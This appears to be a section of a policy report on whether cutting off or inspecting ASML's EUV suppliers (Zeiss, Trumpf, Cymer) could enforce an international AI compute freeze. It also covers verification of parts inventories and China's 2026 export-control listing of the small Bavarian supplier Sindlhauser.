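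Upgrades could raise the fleet's output during a freeze. ASML (2026) expects its sales of service and upgrades to grow by over 30 percent in 2026. In the second quarter they reached €2.8 billion, €300 million more than ASML had expected, because customers wanted their machines to run faster. If upgrades added 10 percent a year to the fleet's output, a fleet that received no new machines would still produce about a third more after three years. To prevent this, a government would have to stop the upgrade kits as well as the new machines. Stopping the kits would take effect quickly, since chipmakers can't use an upgrade they haven't received.

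### What happens when spare parts stop

Of the four cuts, only stopping spare parts would reduce the output of scanners already in use. The most important part is the collector, a mirror that wears out and that only Zeiss supplies. According to Bits&Chips, a light source typically runs for well over a year before it needs a clean collector. Engineers can swap the collector in under eight hours on newer sources, so the main constraint would be the supply of mirrors.

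A worn collector slows a scanner but doesn't stop it. If collectors lost a fifth of their reflectivity each year and replacements stopped, the light available across the fleet would fall to about 80 percent of its normal level after one year, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three. Wafer output would fall a little less, because scanners spend part of their time moving wafers.

Chipmakers could slow this decline by using the dimmest scanners for layers that need less light, or by taking collectors from idle machines. They might also get worn collectors recoated. ASML reports that it reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, though it gives no separate figure for collectors. Fraunhofer researchers had coated full-size collectors by 2012, so Zeiss isn't the only possible source of the coating. Because a collector doesn't form the image, its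 shape can be less accurate than a projection mirror's, so an outsider would probably learn to supply collectors years before it could build an optical column.

Other parts may run out sooner. The droplet generator, part of Cymer's technology, was for years a major cause of downtime, and a scanner can't make EUV light without one. There are no public figures for chip factories' stocks of these parts, so nobody outside the industry can say whether a cut at Cymer would stop the first scanners after weeks or after a year.

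Trumpf has prepared its customers well for an interruption. Sauter says the drive laser is available more than 99 percent of the time, which means less than four days of downtime a year. The company keeps spare parts at the factories and runs parts centres in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A German order could stop new parts from leaving Ditzingen but would have little power over parts already in Taiwan.

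### The engineers on site

ASML's engineers are harder to replace than any stock of parts. An EUV scanner needs constant calibration, software updates and hands-on maintenance. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASML has about 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' factories, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. Each trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised. One engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose that would have stopped the whole machine if it had burst.

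Withdrawing these engineers would probably hurt production faster than any cut in parts, because a factory can't stockpile their work. The order would have to go to ASML. A withdrawal by Trumpf would affect only the hardest repairs, because Trumpf has trained ASML's staff to do over 95 percent of the service work on its lasers. A chipmaker could try to hire the engineers, many of whom live near its factory, and its government might encourage them to accept.

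The restrictions on DUV machines in China provide some evidence, but they have been mild. In April 2024, the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, as Lim (2024) reports in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*. That month, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said there were a limited number of systems that ASML could service only without controlled American parts, according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*. Later that year, ChinaTalk's *Lithography* cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let licences for scanner parts expire.

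These measures did not visibly cripple SMIC, whose advanced capacity nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026 by Morgan Stanley's estimate. But ASML went on servicing most machines in China, so SMIC's growth doesn't show what a complete cut would do. IO+ writes that Chinese factories would see their yields fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. EUV machines would probably be affected sooner than China's DUV machines, because they have a collector facing tin plasma and DUV machines don't.

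### Machines without their maker

*Lithography War*, a November 2026 article by @lithos_graphein, makes the strongest case against cutting off service. It argues that ending ASML's support would give China about 350 immersion scanners to take apart, worth over $25 billion. A Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could then service them and copy them part by part. It would also gain access to the data the machines produce, which even the factories running them can't see today. ASML uses this data to improve its scanners, so @lithos_graphein thinks a Chinese company would learn from it how to develop its own.

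Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* finds the argument reasonable, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports a similar warning from critics of the American bill. Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical about copying. They argue that taking a scanner apart can reveal design choices and speed up work on single components, but not how ASML makes thousands of parts work together within tolerances smaller than an atom. They also note that China still struggles to make the kind of immersion machine ASML sold in the late 2000s.

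Both sides could be right about different tasks. Keeping an existing scanner running is much easier than building one. A Chinese service company could learn to maintain scanners without learning to build them, which would already be a problem for a compute freeze.

The argument applies more strongly to EUV scanners in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Their owners have run them for years and employ some of the world's best process engineers. If Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer stopped sending parts, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have a strong incentive to make their own, and hundreds of machines to learn from. A newcomer could also use the finished Zeiss mirrors in an idle scanner to help check its measuring instruments. A spare-parts cut would slow chip production within a year or two, but it would also start a search for substitutes in the countries best able to find them.

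A government could reduce the incentive to copy the parts by rationing them, for example by sending only enough to keep the fleet at its present output. But as the estimates above suggest, the stock of AI chips would still grow rapidly at that output.

### What else would stop

EUV scanners are also used to make processors for phones and computers, and a growing share of memory chips. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Shilov. SK hynix plans to use EUV for five layers of its newest memory, one more than in the previous generation. Nearly every device with a processor uses memory, so a shortage would affect far more than the most advanced devices.

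Makers of cars and medical devices depend less on EUV because most of their chips are made with older DUV processes. An order covering all of Zeiss's lithography optics or Cymer's DUV lasers would hurt them much more than one limited to EUV. Demand for that equipment is also rising, and ASML expects sales of its non-EUV machines to grow by around 25 percent in 2026.

The other buyers of EUV chips would probably feel a shortage before AI companies did. Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix, according to Patel, and AI companies can outbid phone makers. If worn collectors reduced the fleet's output by a fifth, and AI buyers paid enough to keep all their current scanner time, AI would still use 22 percent of the original capacity, while everyone else's share would fall from 78 percent to 58. Output of phone, computer and other chips would drop by about a quarter, while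 output of AI chips would not fall. To make a parts cut work as a compute freeze, governments would also have to tell the factories which chips to make.

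## Could anyone verify that the parts were not being diverted?

Inspectors could account for complete optical columns almost as easily as for complete scanners, because each column weighs 3.5 tons and Zeiss sells them all to ASML. Single mirrors, replacement collectors and droplet generators would be much harder to track, and they would be useful to a hidden buyer. Published proposals for halting AI development say little about such parts.

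### What the freeze proposals ask for

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed demands on the suppliers. The group, mostly independent researchers, wants a "pause button" that would stop large training runs by restricting access to chips. An international body would keep a register of critical chipmaking items. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

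The register's top tier includes EUV scanners and "key optics and laser systems", such as Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers. Companies would declare what they make, keep tamper-resistant records of every transfer, and label parts with barcodes or radio tags. Inspectors would visit suppliers and chip factories. A company with undeclared transfers or mismatched inventories could lose access to regulated parts.

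The examples fit DUV better than EUV. EUV optics contain no lenses, and the drive laser comes from Trumpf, which isn't on the list. The broad wording could still cover Trumpf, but the register would need a precise entry for its laser. The listed consumables include mask blanks and photoresists but not collectors or droplet generators. The paper also doesn't specify whether the top tier would face stricter rules than the other two.

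Al Ramiah and colleagues rely partly on customs officers to catch diverted goods, but mirrors and lasers going from Germany to the Netherlands cross no customs border. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite a precedent for tracing parts, the American rules on conflict minerals, which require companies to investigate where their tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold come from. The US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly found that many companies could not determine the origin of their minerals. Optics should be easier to trace because each mirror keeps its own serial number, whereas smelters mix ore from many mines.

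The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to large training runs under American and Chinese leadership. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, though the treaty's Executive Council could cap their output. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop.

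The draft treaty's notes name EUV scanners as an input to watch, but not the parts inside them. The treaty's definition of chipmaking equipment covers machines that make, test, assemble or package chips, and leaves the full list to a future annex.

The draft presumes approval for chip sales between member countries, but equipment sales would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want the stricter rule for equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country could join the treaty, build up its chip factories and then leave. If the annex counted optical columns as equipment, Zeiss would need American and Chinese consent for every delivery to ASML. Otherwise, the columns would fall only under a general duty to monitor "key inputs".

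*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready such controls are. It rates watching for new chip factories "high", meaning there is no technological hurdle, and restricting equipment and materials "medium", meaning it would take significant effort in practice. The "medium" rating covers both scanners, which ASML ships by the dozen, and silicon wafers, which factories use by the million.

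*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places equipment restrictions in its top category, "currently deployable", and cites the existing controls on ASML's exports. Its examples are scanners, photomasks and wafers, and do not include optics or lasers.

The two ratings seem to measure different things. A government can refuse an export licence today, but it is much harder to show that no parts got through. Ansari points out that export controls depend on checking where goods end up after a sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide the ability to do either.

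### The dispute over a scanner in China

In spring 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV scanner might have reached China. *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, says that after a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington accounting for every EUV scanner it had made: 314 in operation, 26 decommissioned and none in China. According to the document, ASML automatically detects when a scanner stops, behaves abnormally or loses its connection, and customers cannot move one without ASML's help.

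Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV scanners and components that could be used in them. They refused to show the evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources. They also would not say whether they had seen signs of a complete scanner in China, or why the government had not acted on the evidence. ASML denied the claims and said it had never shipped China any component or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

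Both sides could be telling the truth about components. The officials referred to parts that *could* go into an EUV scanner, while ASML denied shipping parts *specially designed* for one. Some pumps, sensors and electronics could plausibly be used in both EUV and DUV machines, and ASML legally sells many DUV machines to China. Without an agreed list of controlled parts, even perfect shipping records would not show who was right. The claim about transport equipment is more specific, so an inspector with those records could probably check it.

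ASML could account only for its own shipments. *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times in July, reports that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole scanner reached China. Some think parts could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. That would fit Reuters' account of the Shenzhen team buying second-hand parts through intermediaries. People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded".

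By early July nobody had made any evidence public. Dutch customs would handle any investigation, but the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that the government was not conducting one. The MATCH Act could fill one of the gaps if it becomes law, because a proposed amendment would have American officials list critical components.

A treaty body would face the same problem if a government accused someone on the basis of secret evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues model the challenge inspections in their draft on the convention's. The Executive Council would approve these inspections, and its decisions generally need consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block one. Routine counts would be more dependable because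 they don't require an accusation.

### What an inspector could count at each site

The table compares the five sites and excludes High-NA machines. The annual numbers follow from ASML's production plans for 2026 and 2027, since each scanner needs one optical column and one drive laser. The last column is a judgement.

| Site | What to count | Number a year | Weight of each | Buyers | Similar goods from the same company | Chance of hidden stock |
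|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldhoven (ASML) | EUV scanners | 65 to 85 | up to 180 tonnes | a few chipmakers | DUV scanners | very low |
| Oberkochen (Zeiss) | EUV optical columns | 65 to 85 | 3.5 tons | ASML | DUV optics | low for columns, higher for single mirrors |
| Wetzlar (Zeiss) | DUV optics | no public figure | no public figure | mainly ASML | other precision optics | moderate |
| Ditzingen (Trumpf) | drive lasers | 65 to 85 | about 10 tonnes | ASML | industrial lasers, generators | moderate |
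| San Diego (Cymer) | parts of EUV sources | no public figure | varies widely | ASML | DUV lasers | high |

Complete scanners are the easiest items to verify. The most advanced are as large as a school bus, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*, and they need constant maintenance by ASML's staff. They are also in few places. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. There are probably more now, but inspectors could still visit all of them.

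The optical column is the easiest part to verify. Zeiss sells it only to ASML, and it has no use outside an EUV scanner. ASML is waiting for every column Zeiss can make, so missing columns would show up as late deliveries, which makes a hidden stock unlikely.

Inspecting five sites would take few people and little equipment. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals and monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, an average of about two cameras and 33 seals per facility. Ten times as many at each of the five sites would be about 100 cameras and 1,650 seals. American nuclear regulators station two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the same rule would require ten inspectors for the five sites.

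Inspectors could also check for large parts at the factory gates. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of certain missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray it, but they could not go inside the site. This method would work well for optical columns. If a freeze allowed no new scanners, no columns should leave Oberkochen, so inspectors would only have to check whether any did.

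Gate checks would not stop someone from taking out a single mirror. A mirror 45 centimetres wide, the example in Zeiss's slides, would fit in the boot of a car. Thousands of people work in Zeiss's semiconductor division, and inspectors could not search all their cars every day for years. Anyone copying the scanners would need about ten mirrors and a collector for each one, but a single finished mirror could help them check their measuring instruments.

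### Keeping track of mirrors

Inspectors would need an inventory to follow single mirrors. Nuclear inspectors treat plants that handle loose material differently from those that handle countable items. At a plant that processes uranium powder, the books never balance exactly because every measurement has some error. Finished fuel assemblies can be counted one by one, and so can mirrors:

blanks received = mirrors shipped + mirrors in progress + mirrors scrapped

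Zeiss would ship about 650 mirrors a year in 65 columns of ten mirrors each. If each mirror spent nine months in the factory (an invented figure), about 490 would be in progress at any time. Two inspectors with a list of serial numbers could probably check them all in a week.

Scrapped mirrors are the weak point, because someone who copied an EUV machine could make useful chips with mirrors less accurate than Zeiss's current ones. Inspectors would therefore have to watch Zeiss destroy each mirror it rejects.

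Scher and colleagues propose a strict rule of this kind for AI chips. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the treaty body certified their destruction, and owners would need permission to salvage components. The draft has no such rule for chipmaking equipment, which would need one too. The 26 decommissioned scanners would contain about 260 mirrors if they still had all their optics. ASML says it knows where each scanner is, but a scanner that is switched off cannot send the signals ASML uses to monitor working ones.

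Mirrors inside a delivered column are safer because a scanner with a dummy mirror would not print properly, and ASML would notice during testing. Rejects, spares and retired machines are easier targets.

An inventory check would bring inspectors close to the polishing and measuring halls, where they might learn things that would help someone copy Zeiss's methods. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and for sensitive data centres they suggest more automated monitoring and less physical access. The same approach could work at Zeiss, with cameras covering the storerooms and the doors between halls without showing the machines.

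Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA does, because nobody can make it tamper-proof. Inspectors could then tell whether someone had opened a sealed crate of mirrors, but they might find out too late if the thief needed only one mirror.

None of this tracks the spread of knowledge. In the 1970s the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory and used them to start his country's nuclear weapons programme, and an inventory of equipment would not have caught him. Mint's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML says it cannot control where its former employees work.

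### Lasers, light sources and DUV lenses

Complete drive lasers would be nearly as easy to count as optical columns, since they weigh about 10 tonnes each and go only to ASML. Their components would be harder to track because Trumpf sells industrial lasers and radio-frequency generators to many other customers, so an inspector would have to decide which amplifier parts belonged to an EUV laser. Trumpf also keeps spare parts abroad, so a count at Ditzingen alone would miss much of the stock.

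Trumpf could also build up a hidden stock of lasers more easily than Zeiss could of mirrors, because Trumpf can add production lines. But a missing laser would matter less than a missing set of mirrors, since outsiders have several possible substitutes for the laser.

Cymer's parts would be the hardest to verify. Other companies supply the vessel and laser for its light source, so much of a complete source comes together outside San Diego. Droplet generators are much smaller than an optical column, and some would leave San Diego legitimately as replacements for chip factories unless a freeze also stopped spare parts. There are no public figures for how many leave or how many the factories hold.

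Cymer's deliveries would be harder to verify than Zeiss's because ASML owns Cymer. Inspectors could compare Zeiss's delivery records with ASML's purchase records, and the two companies would have to collude to falsify both. For Cymer's shipments to ASML, both sets of records belong to ASML.

At Wetzlar, inspectors would mainly confirm that Zeiss was not assembling EUV columns. They would need access to the building, because a crate of DUV optics might look much like a crate of EUV optics from outside. If the freeze also covered DUV immersion machines, Wetzlar would become one of the main inspection sites, and inspectors would have to distinguish lithography lenses from Zeiss's other products.

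### Does counting optical columns add anything to counting scanners?

Counting optical columns adds little to a count of ordinary ASML scanners, since each scanner contains one column and ASML buys them all:

columns delivered = scanners ASML has accounted for + columns in unfinished machines

By the estimates used earlier, there are roughly 380 columns as of mid-2026, with 340 in finished machines and 40 in unfinished ones. The 380 is an extrapolation, so ten columns could easily be missing without the public figures showing it. Inspectors with both companies' records could get an exact count and then check the unfinished machines in Veldhoven.

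The comparison would make it harder for ASML to hide a scanner, because Zeiss, a separate company in another country, would also have to leave a column out of its records. But a scanner is already very hard to hide, so the extra protection is small.

Counting mirrors at Oberkochen is more useful for catching those that never enter an ASML scanner. If someone diverted a set of mirrors to a copy of ASML's machine, every scanner in ASML's records would still be in place, and only an inventory at Zeiss would reveal the loss. The inventory would not reveal mirrors that the copy's builder had made.

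Counting collectors at Zeiss would matter most if a freeze rationed spare parts. Existing light sources run for well over a year on one collector, so 314 scanners would need fewer than 314 replacements a year. Inspectors could require Zeiss to release a new collector only when a worn one came back. The number of collectors would then stay constant, and anyone who diverted one would have to explain why a scanner was missing its collector.

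## What do these suppliers depend on in turn?

Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer depend on many smaller companies, some of which need materials from China. In July 2026 China cut off materials to one company in ASML's supply chain, a Bavarian firm with about a dozen employees. Four months later the European Union lifted its sanctions on a Chinese textile maker, apparently to restore the firm's supply. Cutting off a small supplier can therefore be a good way to put pressure on a government, but it is usually a poor way to enforce a freeze that has to last for years, because the supplier's customers can often find another within months.

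### China's list of 14

On 23 July 2026 the EU adopted its 21st package of sanctions against Russia. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the package restricted 14 companies in China, four of them in Hong Kong, for allegedly helping Russia's arms industry or helping Russia evade earlier sanctions. The next day China put 14 European entities on its export-control list. One was Sindlhauser Materials, a company in Kempten, Bavaria, that is part of ASML's supply chain.

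The announcement, *商务部公告2026年第30号* (2026) from China's Ministry of Commerce, bans Chinese exporters from selling dual-use goods to the 14 companies and required deals already under way to stop at once. According to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026), these goods include rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. The announcement also bans anyone outside China from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them. A Japanese or Dutch trader that resold such goods to Sindlhauser would break Chinese law and risk losing its own Chinese suppliers. Exporters can ask the ministry for permission in special cases.

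Sources differ on the reason for the listing. The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation. The law firm CMS, in *China expands reporting regime for export control*, reports that the ministry presented the listing as a response to the EU's sanctions. A Bloomberg report, relayed in Obozrevatel's *ЄС готовий послабити повʼязані з Росією санкції* (2026), gives alleged cooperation with Taiwan as the official reason.

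It is also unclear whether China was aiming at ASML. The list includes the arms maker Rheinmetall, a Czech truck maker and a Polish university, which have little to do with lithography. But Obozrevatel writes that China had spent 18 months gathering information on global supply chains, which allowed it to pick out Sindlhauser.

China's export licensing system gives it information about its buyers' supply chains. Industriemagazin's *Seltene Erden* reports that since spring 2025 buyers of controlled rare earths have had to disclose their customers and where the material goes. In 2026 Chinese customs asked a European buyer of indium about its end users for the first time, although indium metal is not on the control list, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. China may therefore know more about the lower levels of Europe's supply chains than European governments do.

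### A dozen people in Kempten

Sindlhauser Materials GmbH makes and resells materials for coating machines. It was founded in 1995 and has 12 employees, according to its entry in the Key to Bavaria company database. Its main products include sputter targets, the blocks from which a coating machine knocks atoms onto a surface. The firm's own description in MedtecLIVE's *Market & Industry* also lists oils, grease and parts made of lanthanum hexaboride, a ceramic that gives off electrons easily when hot.

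There is no public evidence that Sindlhauser supplies Zeiss, although the molybdenum and silicon films on Zeiss's mirrors come from sputter targets. Xataka notes that nobody has said which materials or parts Sindlhauser supplies to ASML. It also isn't public whether the firm sells to ASML directly or through Zeiss or another company. Molybdenum and silicon aren't rare earths, which is slight evidence against a link to the mirrors, but Sindlhauser buys other critical minerals from China too. It could just as well supply a cathode for a measuring machine.

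Sindlhauser gets practically all its rare earths and other critical minerals from China, according to Xataka, which cites Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* reports that the firm could go out of business within months if the restrictions remained.

German authorities looked for other suppliers and for ways to recycle material. Recycling makes sense here because flat sputter targets wear unevenly, and factories usually replace them while most of the material is left. Sindlhauser already recycles, but it can only recover what its customers send back, and the supply shrinks with each round.

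Rheinmetall, a larger company, said its stocks and range of suppliers would limit the effect of the same ban, according to S&P Global's *Rheinmetall downplays impact of China's rare earth export curbs* (2026). A firm of 12 people has less money for stockpiles and less time to look for alternatives.

### One Chinese firm for one German firm

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. They discussed an exchange in which China would take Sindlhauser off its list and the EU would lift its restrictions on a Chinese company it accused of helping Russia. The EU would go first, and all 27 member states had to agree.

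The company is Yusha Group, a textile maker, according to UA.News' *EU considers lifting sanctions on Yusha in exchange for Beijing's concessions*, which relays the South China Morning Post. China also promised that Yusha would not supply banned goods to buyers with links to Russia's military.

The EU took Yusha off its sanctions list on 26 November. The same day, China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it hoped for more like it, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). The ministry also said it was reviewing applications from EU companies that wanted to leave China's list, but it named none of them. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 connected the announcement to Sindlhauser. As of 4 December there was no report that China had removed Sindlhauser, so the EU was still waiting for China to complete its side of the apparent bargain.

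There is also no sign that EUV production suffered. Dünya's *Çin'in hamleleri Avrupa'yı sıkıştırdı* notes that there is no confirmed statement that the problem stopped ASML's production or deliveries. The risk of damage was apparently enough to make the EU give way 125 days after the listing.

Europe has made similar concessions elsewhere. In October 2025 the Dutch government seized control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, from its Chinese parent company. China restricted exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips in response, and Honda, Volkswagen and Bosch had to halt some production. European carmakers then relied more on the Chinese chipmaker Yangjie. When the EU later sanctioned Yangjie, the car industry warned of a supply crisis lasting weeks and the EU moved to exempt the company, as Tom's Hardware's *EU moves to exempt sanctioned Chinese chipmaker* reports.

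These cases are fair evidence of how quickly European governments respond when a factory is about to run short. They are weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a compute freeze, because the EU gave up little each time. Taking a textile firm off a list is much easier than abandoning a policy that a government considers vital to its safety.

### Rare earths in lithography machines

The Sindlhauser listing followed broader Chinese controls on rare earths. Industriemagazin reports that China required export licences for seven rare earths in spring 2025, for buyers anywhere in the world, and added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium in October. The October rules would also have applied outside China, to products in which Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of the value. For a $350 million scanner, the threshold would be $350,000.

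ASML uses several rare earths in its DUV and EUV machines. In October 2025 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that ASML and its supply chain had materials for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* (2025). He was speaking to reassure investors, and his statement doesn't show how much material the smallest suppliers hold. China then suspended that month's export controls as part of a trade truce with the United States, so nobody has tested his claim. *China Exportkontrollen Roboter* (2026) reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027.

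A shortage of yttrium gives some idea of what happens when stocks run out. *Seltene Erden* (2026), an article on the investor site Finanztrends, reports that yttrium deliveries to the United States fell by 94 percent after China introduced its controls. One maker of special coatings used up its stock and stopped selling.

Lanthanum, the rare earth in Sindlhauser's best-known ceramic, was not among the 12 rare earths China named in its 2025 export controls. The firm's trouble therefore probably comes from other materials, or from Chinese sellers who prefer to avoid a listed customer altogether.

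China has also acted against companies that might replace its supplies. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are part of Washington's effort to build an alternative supply chain, according to Bloomberg's *China places two US rare earths producers on export control list* (2026).

China processes 91 percent of the world's rare earths, but it has less leverage over lithography than its share would imply. Carmakers need tonnes of rare earths, while a 12-person firm that makes specialised parts probably needs kilograms. The 9 percent processed elsewhere could meet that demand many times over, unless the firm needs one of the heavy rare earths that hardly anyone outside China can purify.

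### How long a replacement takes

Being hard to replace means something different for Sindlhauser than for Zeiss:

| | Zeiss's EUV optics | Sindlhauser's materials |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | roughly 9,300 in the semiconductor division | about 12 |
| Other makers | none | several for sputter targets, unknown for the product in ASML's chain |
| Slowest step for a newcomer | learning to polish and measure the mirrors | getting the raw material and the customer's approval |
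| Likely time to replace | about ten years | months, perhaps a year |

The last row is an estimate. Two other German firms sell the same general type of product. GfE makes sputter targets up to four metres long and gets some of its raw material from its own corporate group, according to SVC's *GfE Fremat GmbH*. E-MRS's *HMW Hauner GmbH* describes a firm that makes targets in quantities from a few grams to a few kilograms. Neither profile mentions lanthanum hexaboride, so the two firms may not be able to replace everything Sindlhauser makes.

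Switching to another supplier also takes time. Defence24's *Chinese sanctions and their impact on European supply chains* says that finding a new source for a raw material can take several months, and that a customer may have to test the new material, approve it for production and adjust its own process.

The listing bans sales to Sindlhauser but not sales of the same material to its competitors, so it does not stop customers from switching to one of them. A competitor could still apply for a Chinese licence, although China could refuse if it worked out where the material was going. Customers could not replace Zeiss in this way, because no other company has its skill and equipment.

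A stop at any supplier holds up production for roughly as long as this:

length of the stoppage = time to replace the supplier − stocks

If ASML's supply chain held three months' stock of a small firm's material and needed nine months to replace it, production would stop for six months. At the 2026 rate of 65 scanners a year, that would delay about 32 scanners. If replacing Zeiss took ten years and the optics already delivered lasted seven months, production would stop for more than nine years.

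The two cases suggest why enforcement further down the chain doesn't necessarily last longer. Suppliers at the lower levels are often small companies that adapt a fairly common process for one customer, and a larger company can take over the work when it becomes urgent. A short stoppage, or the threat of one, is enough for a government that wants to force a concession, but enforcing a freeze requires a stoppage that lasts for years.

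Smaller suppliers are also harder to supervise. A treaty body could station inspectors at Zeiss, but it could hardly do so at each of ASML's 5,000 suppliers and the companies that supply them. It might not know that some of these companies matter.

Some inputs far down the chain are still hard to replace, including Zerodur and ULE, the low-expansion materials used for EUV mirrors. Schott, a German company that belongs to the same foundation as Zeiss, makes Zerodur, and Corning in the United States makes ULE. Stopping both companies would probably hurt Zeiss for longer than stopping Sindlhauser.

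Tin, by contrast, is essential for producing EUV light, but scanners use very little of it. At 300 grams a day each, all 314 scanners together would use at most about 34 tonnes a year, while the world's mines produce roughly 300,000 tonnes. Each input therefore needs its own estimate of replacement time, however many steps it is from the finished scanner.

### Would a country damage machines it wants?

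Taiwan and South Korea would probably not carry out a threat to cut off Zeiss's materials, because they need ASML's scanners and a cutoff would only delay their own orders.

The argument is much weaker for China, which can't buy EUV scanners. kdwalmsley, in the opinion newsletter *Chip Wars Update*, argues that China responded to the export bans by building its own EUV industry and by moving against ASML's suppliers. The newsletter overstates how close China is, since the Chinese prototype hasn't made a working chip. But even without a finished scanner, moving against the suppliers makes sense for China if its rivals lose more than it does, and those rivals own most of the world's AI chips and all the known EUV scanners.

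A long stoppage would also hurt China. It buys many DUV machines from ASML, which also have Zeiss lenses, and Chinese companies use foreign chips made with EUV. China therefore has good reason to prefer threats that it can withdraw. Its treatment of Sindlhauser fits this, since it allowed exceptions and offered to take the firm off the list in return for a concession.

A compute freeze would change these incentives again. If Germany had already ordered Zeiss and Trumpf to stop, China could not pressure Germany by threatening EUV production. It would have to threaten something Germany still wanted to produce, such as cars, whose production takes tonnes of rare-earth magnets. The freeze could then collapse over a shortage unrelated to lithography, however hard Zeiss's mirrors were to copy.
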